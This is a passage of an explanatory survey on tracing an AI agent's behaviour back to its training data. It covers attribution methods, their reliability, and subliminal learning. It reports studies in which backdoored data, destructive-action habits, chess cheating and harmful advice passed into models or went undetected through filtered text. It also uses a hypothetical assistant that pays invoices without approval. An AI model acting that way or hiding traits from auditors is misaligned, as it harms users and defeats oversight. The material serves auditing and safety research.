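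MAGIC computes the slope exactly, but predictions made from that slope are approximate. For the one-number model trained to its minimum, MAGIC would also predict −75 where retraining gives −100. The predictions work well when the removed items are a small share of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, leaving out a different random 1% of the training items each time. MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, but became less accurate as more data was removed.

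Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an item's importance roughly doubles the effect of that change. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, so an operator may have to adjust the settings before the run.

Each behaviour requires another backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as the original training. An auditor with 50 test questions would need 50 passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes by running each one on a weighted mixture of questions. They estimate the scores for all the questions from a few well-chosen mixtures and one forward calculation for each, which takes less compute than a backward pass.

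The same method can score whole episodes of behaviour. *GUILD* (2026) uses it in imitation learning to estimate how each recorded demonstration affected the trained system. If an agent trains on its own successful attempts, as PEAM's Minecraft player does, its operator could score those attempts in the same way.

### Comparing items inside the model

Representation methods compare what happens inside the model when it processes an item and when it produces the behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that gradients over billions of weights take a lot of storage and spread each item's effect too thinly. Their method, RepT, records two short lists of numbers from one layer. The first is the layer's internal state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. The second is the gradient at the first token of the response, which describes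 how that state would need to change to make the response more likely.

RepT joins the two lists and does the same for the unwanted output. An item's score is the cosine similarity between its joined list and the output's, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. To choose the layer, the program runs a small set of examples and finds where the internal state changes most from one layer to the next. It can also score the individual tokens of a high-scoring item. In a long email, this might highlight the sentence with the $900 limit.

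Li and colleagues tested RepT on LoRA-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, after hiding harmful or backdoored examples among ordinary training data. At least 98% of the 100 top-scoring items came from the hidden set. But a RepT score measures resemblance in the model's internal representations rather than in wording. It doesn't predict how much the probability of payment would fall without the email, so an operator would have to retrain the model without it to find out.

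### Training the model on its own output

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the question. They estimate how training on the output would change the model's loss on each training item. Their method, DABGO, works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy on the output for ten small steps, so that the output becomes more likely.
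3. Train the other copy for ten steps in the opposite direction, so that the output becomes less likely.
4. Compute the loss of every training item under both copies, and rank the items by the size of the difference.

The influence formula helps explain why this can work. H⁻¹ is symmetric, so swapping the item and the output gives the same number, provided f is the loss on the output. For small changes, training on the item would therefore change the loss on the output by the same amount as training on the output would change the loss on the item. DABGO scales its steps with a rough substitute for H⁻¹, computed in one pass over the training items. After that, each new output needs only 20 training steps and two ordinary readings of each item.

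The ranking doesn't show whether an item encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The $500 instruction and the $900 email might both score highly for the same payment, even though the instruction discouraged it and the email encouraged it. An operator could recover the direction of each effect by keeping the sign of the difference.

Berdoz and colleagues also compared DABGO with BM25, a standard keyword search. They trained the model for one step on each method's top-ranked items and measured how much the probability of the output changed. For text based on Wikipedia, BM25's top match had a larger effect than DABGO's. DABGO did better with longer lists of items. A keyword search is therefore a sensible first step when an output repeats a fact from its source.

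### What the log has to contain

| Method | Needed from the log | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Full text of the items, final weights | One curvature estimate per model, then one gradient per item |
| Trajectory methods | The same, plus batches in order, optimiser settings and checkpoints | Gradients along the run |
| Replayed run (MAGIC) | Everything needed for an exact replay, including seeds | Three to five times the cost of training, per behaviour |
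| Representation gradients (RepT) | Items with prompt and response marked, final weights | One forward and one backward pass per item |
| Perturbation on the output (DABGO) | Full text of the items, final weights | 20 training steps per output, then two readings of each item |

All five score the text that the program trained on. If the assistant turned the outside email into question-and-answer pairs, the operator can use the pairs' lineage to assign their scores to the email. Under the first-order estimate, the effect of removing a group of items is the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the email led to three pairs, and removing them would change the logarithm of the payment's probability by an estimated −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, the estimate for removing all three is −0.8. Removing them would then cut the probability by slightly more than half. If a pair came from the merged invoice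 rule, attribution can't divide its score among the owner's message, the email and the assistant's note.

Reinforcement learning needs a more detailed record than one gradient for each training step. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to some of the attempts that did so, then tried to trace the behaviour back to the rewarded attempts. When the record held only one gradient per step, all the attempts in that step had the same score, so the scores could show which steps had changed the model but not which attempts within them mattered.

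Nautiyal's training logs also stored hashes of the attempts instead of their text, so Nautiyal could not score the original attempts individually and had to generate new ones from a saved checkpoint. The log must therefore contain the text of the attempts, their rewards, and enough checkpoints to recompute each attempt's gradient separately.

An outside auditor might have the log but not the adapter. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that a substitute model trained on the same data gave useful scores only if it belonged to the same family of architectures as the original, though its size could differ.

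### Concepts and parts of the model

The owner of the accounts assistant may care more about a general tendency to act without approval than about one invoice. Scores for a single output tend to favour items with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output with a concept, represented as a direction v in the numbers a layer of the model produces. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing the layer's numbers when the model shows a trait and when it doesn't. The behaviour f then becomes the strength of the layer's activity along v, and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

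They also derive two shortcuts that leave out the curvature. Projection difference compares the activity along v for the training response with the activity for the response the model would have given by itself. A large difference means the item teaches something the model didn't already do. Vector filter uses only the training response. For 1,000 items, the full calculation took 1,170 seconds, projection difference took 142 and vector filter took 57.

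Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on training sets in which half the examples contained faults, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, that can make a model trained on them behave badly in unrelated conversations. When they removed the items the methods ranked highest and retrained, the models scored much lower for the unwanted trait. For the accounts assistant, somebody would first have to find a direction that represents acting without approval rather than, for example, any mention of invoices.

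Attribution can also target one part of a model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), the formula uses only the gradients and curvature of that part's weights, and f becomes a test of what the part does. The experiments concern induction heads, small components that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely. The items that most influenced these heads were very repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

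Chen, Luo and Pan then retrained small models with some of the top-scoring items removed or duplicated. Removing these items delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads appear sooner. Removing or duplicating random items had little effect. But the heads eventually reached a similar strength in all cases, so the top-scoring items affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed.

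An adapter is already a separate set of weights, so an operator can apply the same restriction to it without first finding the relevant weights. In PEAM, for example, an operator could compute the scores for a crafting habit over only the crafting adapter.

### Why an agent's updates may be easier to attribute

An adapter has fewer weights than a full model, so its gradients take less space. An agent's log may hold thousands of items, while a pretraining corpus holds billions, so the operator can score every logged item without a keyword filter. The updates are also short, and the log records their order.

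The clearest evidence for the value of short runs comes from *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), which applied MAGIC to small language models learning arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Growth of 0.4% per step multiplies a number by about 10⁵³ over the full run, but only by about 1.5 over 100 steps. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but they then had little relation to the results of retraining. When the calculation covered only 100 steps from a saved checkpoint of the larger model, the scores' correlation with the results of retraining was between 0.86 and 0.99.

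These results may not carry over to agents, because Lee and colleagues trained whole models on large batches. In one comparison with the smaller model, the correlation fell to 0.08 when they used much smaller batches and more steps. The Gemma-2B result is closer to an agent's situation because it used LoRA, but each removal involved only 1% of the data. If the accounts assistant trains on three items, removing one removes a third of the data, and the first-order estimate may be very inaccurate, as in the one-number model.

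For such a small update, the operator does not need an estimate. Training three more adapters, each without one of the items, takes about as much compute as a single pass of MAGIC. This retraining measures the effects directly, and the operator can then test the new adapters on as many behaviours as needed. Estimates become more useful as the number of items grows.

The advantage also shrinks as updates accumulate. An item from March affects the starting point of every later update, so a calculation working backward from December has to pass through every update in between. The calculation treats the later items as fixed. Suppose the outside email led the assistant to pay an invoice in April, and the assistant then trained on its own note that the payment had gone well. Without the email, that note might never have existed, but attribution counts it as an independent cause. The operator has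 to use the log's lineage to connect the note to the email.

Lee and colleagues also found that the rankings of individual items were almost unrelated when runs used different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Broad patterns, such as which kinds of training data mattered most, were similar across runs. An operator who has lost the training order and the seeds might still learn which kinds of item tend to matter, but not which email affected a particular adapter.

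### Items that are not in the log

Data attribution methods score only the items they are given. Zhang and colleagues exclude missing training data from their study because measuring how much each training item contributes is not a well-defined task without the items.

Suppose the one-number model's log omits the 900 and lists only the three 500s, but the model's value is still 600. The influence formula then gives about +33 for each logged item, so removing any of them would seem to raise the value. None of these scores explains why the value is above 500. Methods that only rank items make the problem even harder to notice, because some item always ranks first. If the assistant's log omitted the outside email, an unrelated invoice might rank first.

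A replay before scoring would expose the gap, since training on the three logged limits gives 500 instead of 600.

Tracing a behaviour to the frozen base model is harder, because the agent's log doesn't include that model's training data. If the assistant would have paid the $850 invoice even without its adapter, the cause may be the base model or the prompt. The operator can check by switching off the adapter and presenting the same invoice.

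## How far attribution can be trusted

Every attribution method ranks some logged item first, so the owner of the accounts assistant needs to know how often the top item contributed to the behaviour. Researchers can measure this by setting up cases with a known answer, or by removing the top items and retraining. Several groups did this in 2026 and found that the methods were better at finding related items than at predicting the effect of removing them.

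### Whether top-ranked items contain what the model learned

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) created cases with a known answer by controlling what their models could learn. They picked a grammatical pattern, such as the use of "himself" in "The boy hurt himself", then trained one small model on all the training sentences and another on only those without the pattern. If only the first model preferred the correct sentence to "The boy hurt herself", they took this as evidence that the withheld sentences had taught the pattern. They then calculated influence scores for the first model and counted how many of the ten top-scoring sentences contained the pattern. They did the same with facts, such as which city is a country's capital.

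| What the model learned | Share of the top ten that contained it, at best |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and the use of words such as "anymore" | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

These are the best results from three versions of the influence function. A keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time and matched the best influence scores for word order in questions, but did worse on everything else.

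Many of the other top-scoring sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could help a model learn which pronouns go with "boy". The results for facts were less encouraging. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because they were short.

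The model didn't always need to be trained on a statement of a fact to get it right. With the full training text, it got roughly 660 of the supported facts right, and a model trained without the supporting sentences failed on only 261 of those. The filter may have missed some wordings, but a model can also correctly predict a fact from related text. So an item that states a rule isn't necessarily why an agent follows it.

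Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Without this subtraction, the rankings for "himself" and "anymore" were much less useful. The owner of the accounts assistant could similarly score each item by its influence on paying the $850 invoice minus its influence on asking for approval. A score for the payment alone might only pick out items about invoices.

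Facts and reasoning also seem to depend on training data in different ways. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models relied on a mostly separate set of documents for each factual question. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents influenced many questions of one type, often because they showed a method, and each document mattered less. Sindlinger and colleagues reported that even for facts, documents supporting the answer appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

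Rules were also harder to trace than simple facts in later experiments. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained adapters on invented knowledge, which the model could have learned only from their documents. When the model learned from a single document that a made-up function always returns a certain value, the best gradient method ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When the model learned rules, such as which queue should handle stalled vehicles, no standard gradient method found more than 32% of the source documents.

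The accounts assistant might get a supplier's bank details from one item, while its readiness to act without approval might come from small contributions by hundreds of items, none of which would stand out.

### Errors in the scores

A method can find relevant items and still misjudge how much each one mattered. Deng and colleagues tested for this error in trajectory methods, which follow an item's effect through the training run. They left an item out of one update, finished the training, and compared the actual change in the model's loss with the predicted change. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the method ordered the items correctly and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

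| Model | Learning rate | Formula for simple updates | Formula matched to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Even with the matched formula, the Llama scores were poor at the higher learning rate. Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear, and hardware noise added little. On small image models, the method ranked items within a single training step almost perfectly near the end of the run, so it should work best on an agent's most recent update.

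Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error without retraining. On the image models, the estimate's rank correlation with the real error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If the method works as well on adapters, an operator could use it to mark the scores that need checking.

Running several attribution methods and looking for agreement may not help an auditor catch mistakes, because the methods can rank the same documents differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 adapters, using 1,000 training documents for each. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. Rank correlations between families were low. Methods within the gradient family also ranked the documents differently,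 even though they used very similar information.

Schoenegger and Roth then set an easier test, which checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family of methods, and the only pairings across families to exceed 65% were between methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings. These figures may overstate agreement, because the test fitted the direction of the relationship separately for each output, so two methods that always ranked documents in opposite orders would have passed.

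The families picked up different kinds of similarity. Keyword methods often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, while some other methods grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so their comparison can't show which method was right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that gives the answer they want. In a payment dispute, the parties should therefore agree on a method before anyone sees its results.

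### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same items

If a score is right, removing the items that encourage a behaviour should weaken that behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 64,000 examples and used influence functions to find the 1,600 that most encouraged it to decline unanswerable questions and the 1,600 that most discouraged it. They then retrained the model after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the questions and replacing the answers. As a control, they made the same changes to random examples.

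Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and varying the number of examples or their weight produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the examples worked much better. Replacing their answers with refusals raised the share of unanswerable questions that the largest model declined from 47% to 60–63%, depending on the group of examples. Doing the same to random examples raised it only to 50%.

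They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. These are the largest model's scores on HarmBench, a public safety test on which a higher score is safer:

| Change to 1,600 examples | Examples ranked as encouraging refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Answers replaced with refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
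| Answers replaced with agreement to help | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal did less damage than deleting random ones, and Luo and colleagues' figures show the same pattern on four other tests of harmful requests. Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples should have raised the HarmBench score, but it lowered it.

Rewriting the examples selected by score had more effect than rewriting random ones, so the scores are informative. But rewriting also trains the model on 1,600 new examples, so the result doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour. The owner of the accounts assistant wants to know whether the payment would have happened without the outside email. Deletion tests that question, and the scores did badly on the deletion test.

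This result is much worse than the rank correlation of 0.97 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported for MAGIC, but the experiments differ. MAGIC follows the actual training run, while Luo and colleagues used an approximation based on the final weights. Ilyas and Engstrom also predicted changes in loss after removing random items, whereas Luo and colleagues counted refusals after removing the items with the most extreme scores. That count may miss small changes in the probability of refusing.

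Another possible explanation is that the remaining 62,400 examples taught the same behaviour. If so, the deleted examples could have contributed to it without being necessary.

### When several items teach the same thing

Suppose three employees tell the accounts assistant, in separate sessions, to pay courier invoices without asking, and any one session is enough to teach it the rule. If the operator retrains the assistant without one of the sessions, it still learns the rule from the other two, so the measured effect of each session is zero. But if the operator removes all three, the assistant doesn't learn the rule.

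A Shapley calculation divides credit among the sessions by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could arrive. In any order, the first session teaches the rule and gets all the credit, because the later ones add nothing. The three sessions can arrive in six orders, and each comes first in two of them, so each gets one third of the credit.

An action can also depend on two sessions together. Suppose a manager tells the assistant in one session that suppliers on the "blue list" need no approval, and a colleague adds a courier firm to the list in another. The assistant must learn from both sessions to pay that firm without asking, so removing either one stops these payments. The Shapley calculation averages over both orders in which the sessions could be added. In each order, the second session completes the rule and gets all the credit, so each session gets half on average.

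With 1 standing for the whole behaviour, the results are:

| | Three sessions, each sufficient | Two sessions, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing all | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Adding up the effects of single removals gives the wrong total when items substitute for or depend on one another. The first-order estimate for a group is also a sum of separate scores, so it can't account for either relationship.

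Which number to use depends on the purpose:

- **Debugging.** The owner who wants to stop the courier payments needs the effect of removing all three sessions. Checking them one at a time would wrongly clear every one of them.
- **Blame.** Shapley shares are a better starting point, because they don't let each employee escape responsibility by pointing to the other two. But they depend on how the log divides the material. If one employee had given the instruction in two sessions, there would be four sufficient sessions, and that employee's share would rise from a third to a half. The shares also take no account of who had the authority to give the instruction.
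- **Deletion.** If one employee asks the firm to delete a session, the right comparison is a model trained without that session. That model would still pay courier invoices, so the assistant's continuing to do so is no sign that the deletion failed. If the request covers all three sessions, the rule should go too. A zero effect on this rule also doesn't mean that the session had no effect on anything else.

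Exact Shapley shares need the result for every possible subset of items. Three items have eight subsets, but 20 have more than a million. For image generators, *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) describes a way to avoid most of the retraining this would require. The developer trains a separate model on each source and combines them, so leaving one out gives exactly the same result as retraining without that source. This works only if no part of the combining method was learned from all the sources. An operator could try the same with one adapter per session, but the assistant might then fail to learn rules that depend on two sessions together.

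Yu and colleagues tested how redundancy affects attribution scores. They increased the number of documents that taught each made-up function from 1 to 50 and measured the share of those documents that appeared at the top of the ranking. The share fell from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

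The usual training loss explains part of the decline. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a token's gradient is scaled by (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact from many documents, p may be 0.99, which shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size. The tokens that state the fact then count for less than the unimportant ones around them. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the log-odds loss, −log[p / (1 − p)], and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, the share of correct documents among those ranked highest rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

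They also tested the new loss by retraining on an existing benchmark of facts. Removing TRAK's top-ranked documents lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, the new loss and the ten-token average together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. These tests covered only single-token answers, so the improvement may be smaller for longer actions such as paying an invoice.

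A document can score high under the corrected method even if removing it wouldn't change the answer. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them would probably have almost no effect. The method finds the whole group, which is what the owner needs for debugging.

### Training order and random seeds

Redundant items also make attribution depend more on training order. If the assistant trains on the three courier sessions in turn, it learns the rule from the first, and the other two barely change the assistant. A method that adds up the effect of each update as it happens would give nearly all the credit to whichever session came first. Averaged over all six orders, each session's share of the credit would be a third, as in the Shapley calculation.

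*f-INE* (2025) shows a similar effect in a trained classifier. An example got a high influence score when it was the first of its class in the training order, and a much lower score when it came later. In the one-number model of payment limits, by contrast, the last item had the largest effect. An auditor therefore can't correct for order with a rule that early or late items matter more.

Retraining is the standard for judging attribution, but its results vary too. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared scores across random seeds, training orders and batch sizes, and found that those from removing each item and retraining were among the least stable. One retraining run without the outside email may therefore differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the email.

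The usual remedy is to repeat the training with many seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on a small version of GPT-2. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 more, each without one of the examples being tested. They needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples.

An average over seeds can also hide an effect. Suppose the operator trains the assistant's adapter many times with different seeds and records the largest invoice that it pays without asking. With a certain note in the training data, the limit is always $600. Without the note, it is $500 in half the runs and $700 in the other half. The average is $600 either way, so comparing averages shows no effect, even though the note makes the limit the same in every run.

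In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how an item changes the whole range of outcomes across training runs. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction modestly but greatly increased the spread between runs. They found similar examples among images of handwritten digits and confirmed them by retraining.

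A disputed payment concerns one adapter, so the operator can retrain it with the same data order and seeds, leaving out only the email. Repeating the test with other seeds shows whether the email would usually have had the same effect, which matters more when deciding whether to change the rules on outside emails.

### Testing a suspected cause

These problems are less serious if the operator uses the scores only to decide what to test. The top-ranked items in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment were often relevant, and intervening on the top-ranked items in Luo and colleagues' experiment worked better than intervening on random examples. The operator may also be able to retrain a small adapter dozens of times.

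Scoring items in groups deals with much of the redundancy. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, defines a group's influence as the difference between a model trained on everything and one trained without that group. Retraining for every group would take too long, so the method approximates the second model by unlearning. For an agent, the operator can use the lineage in the log to form groups, such as all the items from one session or every question-and-answer pair that descends from the outside email. But grouping by source would still separate the three employees' identical instructions, so the operator should also group items by content.

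An operator could check a suspected cause of the courier payments as follows:

1. Use attribution, a keyword search and the lineage to collect all the suspect items.
2. Retrain the adapter without them, using several seeds.
3. Retrain it without the same number of randomly chosen items, using the same seeds.
4. If the payments stop only in step 2, put the suspect items back one group at a time.

With ten seeds, the first comparison requires 20 new adapters, plus ten trained on the full log. The random removals matter because deleting any items can change a model, as it did in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Step 4 can distinguish redundant causes from joint ones. If restoring any one of the three employees' sessions brings the payments back, each session is sufficient on its own. If the payments return only when both the blue-list rule and the courier's entry are restored, the assistant needed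 both.

A positive result is more informative than a negative one. If the payments stop whenever the suspect items are removed but continue when random items are removed instead, the owner has good evidence that the suspect items caused them. If the payments continue without the suspect items, those items may still have caused the behaviour, along with others that the owner hasn't found. The base model may also have behaved this way before the adapter's first update.

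## Why readable items may not reveal what the model learned

Retraining without a suspect item can explain a payment that the accounts assistant has already made, but its owner would rather read the log beforehand and predict what the assistant will do. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways in which a reader can get such predictions badly wrong, even when the log is complete and accurate. These findings challenge the case for a provenance log, which assumes that reading it helps with prediction.

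### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) with the words "You love owls", and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained another copy of the same model on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the second copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning, and they call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. Teachers with generally harmful behaviour also passed it on through lists of numbers.

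An auditor might distrust a log full of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and asked it for faithful paraphrases of 1,000 sentences. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. The sentences had nothing to do with animals in one version of the experiment and were negative about the animal the first model had been told to love in the other, with lines such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing."

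The table gives the rise in the student's preference for the animal, in percentage points, compared with a student whose teacher had no favourite.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

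A log of the hostile dolphin experiment would contain 10,000 insults to dolphins. Anyone who read it would expect the student to like dolphins less, or at most as much as before.

Hidden hints in the wording are an unlikely explanation. According to a second check, the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin sentences. When a teacher with no favourite paraphrased the same insults, its student's preference for dolphins did not change significantly. However, the researchers read the sentences that the second check flagged, but no person checked the paraphrases as a whole. The experiment also covered only one small model and a harmless trait.

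Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal state to shift its behaviour. The paper found that a prompt to love cats has much the same effect as one such vector. The vector makes the model mention cats more often, but it also affects unrelated choices, such as which digit comes next in a list. A filter removes the mentions of cats from the training data but leaves the digits. Training then pushes the student towards the same vector, because the vector makes those digits more likely, and the student acquires the preference for cats as well.

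When Blank and colleagues cancelled the learned vector in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. The explanation also accounts for why the effect usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, since a preference for cats would have different side effects on digits in a different model.

### Why adapters are especially exposed

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is an artifact of one training technique. They repeated the number experiment on open models with LoRA adapters of different ranks (the rank sets an adapter's size). Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

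Subliminal learning also depended on the prompt. A student model whose teacher model was biased towards wolves named them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

Others have confirmed the link with LoRA. Blank and colleagues tried full training on three models and saw no transfer in any. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI research agents found the same rise and fall with rank. The agents also restored transfer at a rank where it had failed, by restricting which part of the model the adapters covered.

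This risk applies to an agent that learns through adapters, because it would use LoRA. Its operator can't simply choose a safe rank, since in Nief and colleagues' tests a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The operator would also normally run the agent with the system prompt it had in training, and transfer was strongest under that condition. In a system like TMEM, the same model writes the question-and-answer pairs and trains on them, so the teacher and student share a base model. Judging by these experiments, full training would avoid the problem, but the operator could no longer remove what the agent had learned by detaching an adapter.

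It is also unclear whether the LoRA explanation covers the paraphrase experiment or the most consistent of Cloud and colleagues' results. These used OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not check.

An agent that repeatedly trains on its own output could keep a trait through many rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a teacher that named owls in every answer wrote numbers to train a student, which wrote numbers to train the next student, for ten generations. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers for producing a lot of usable data.

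Without the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal states were still shifted in the teacher's direction on every question. A behavioural test with the wrong prompt could therefore miss a trait that returns in ordinary use.

### Unsafe habits and new skills

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that screened data can also pass on a tendency to delete records, which would matter more in an accounts assistant than a taste for dolphins. They trained a teacher model to choose destructive actions, such as deleting a file or closing an account, when milder ones were available. The teacher then wrote short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "clear" or "wipe".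 One plan that passed the filter was to record the results of a load test with a report-writing tool.

They trained adapters on the surviving plans and tested the students in a simulated system where actions took effect:

| Model | Episodes in which it irreversibly destroyed something |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 33.9% |

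An AI auditor reread the 1,200 plans and removed one, and students trained on the rest were no safer. The outcome also varied a lot between runs. In a simpler test, three students trained by the same procedure chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the prompt explicitly forbade destruction, though, the students rarely chose it.

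Skills can transfer as well. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher was trained to count letters and then answered thousands of general questions unrelated to spelling. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, a teacher that cheated at computer chess generated lists of numbers. A student trained only on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of its games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues used adapters for all their students.

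### What the name of the writer adds

Closer reading won't find the trait because it isn't in the meaning of the text. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording the text doesn't reliably remove the trait either, but that a modified training method reduced transfer while keeping most of the intended learning.

The provenance log can still help if it records which model wrote each item and the full prompt that model had at the time. In the dolphin experiment, the paraphrases were clean, but an auditor could have read in the teacher's prompt that it loved dolphins. Dang and colleagues' teacher had its habit in its weights, so an auditor would have learned nothing from its prompt but could still have used the log to find which model to test. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks and recording which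 teacher a model learned from. Gisler and colleagues also think that tracking the source and examining the teacher may work where inspecting content fails.

Such a test has to cover more than the trait the auditor suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher with one trait can strengthen a different trait in its student. The log should also name writers from outside the firm, because ordinary prose carried a trait between different kinds of model in work that Vo and colleagues cite.

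If a writer turns out to have a bad habit, the operator can use the log to find every update that included its text. The operator can then test the adapters those updates produced, since not all of them will have acquired the habit.

### Narrow training and broad change

Sometimes a reader can see that the items are bad but can't tell how far the damage will spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money, and called for the end of humanity. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on other subjects.

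Anyone who read those training items could have predicted more insecure code. Few people would have predicted the rest.

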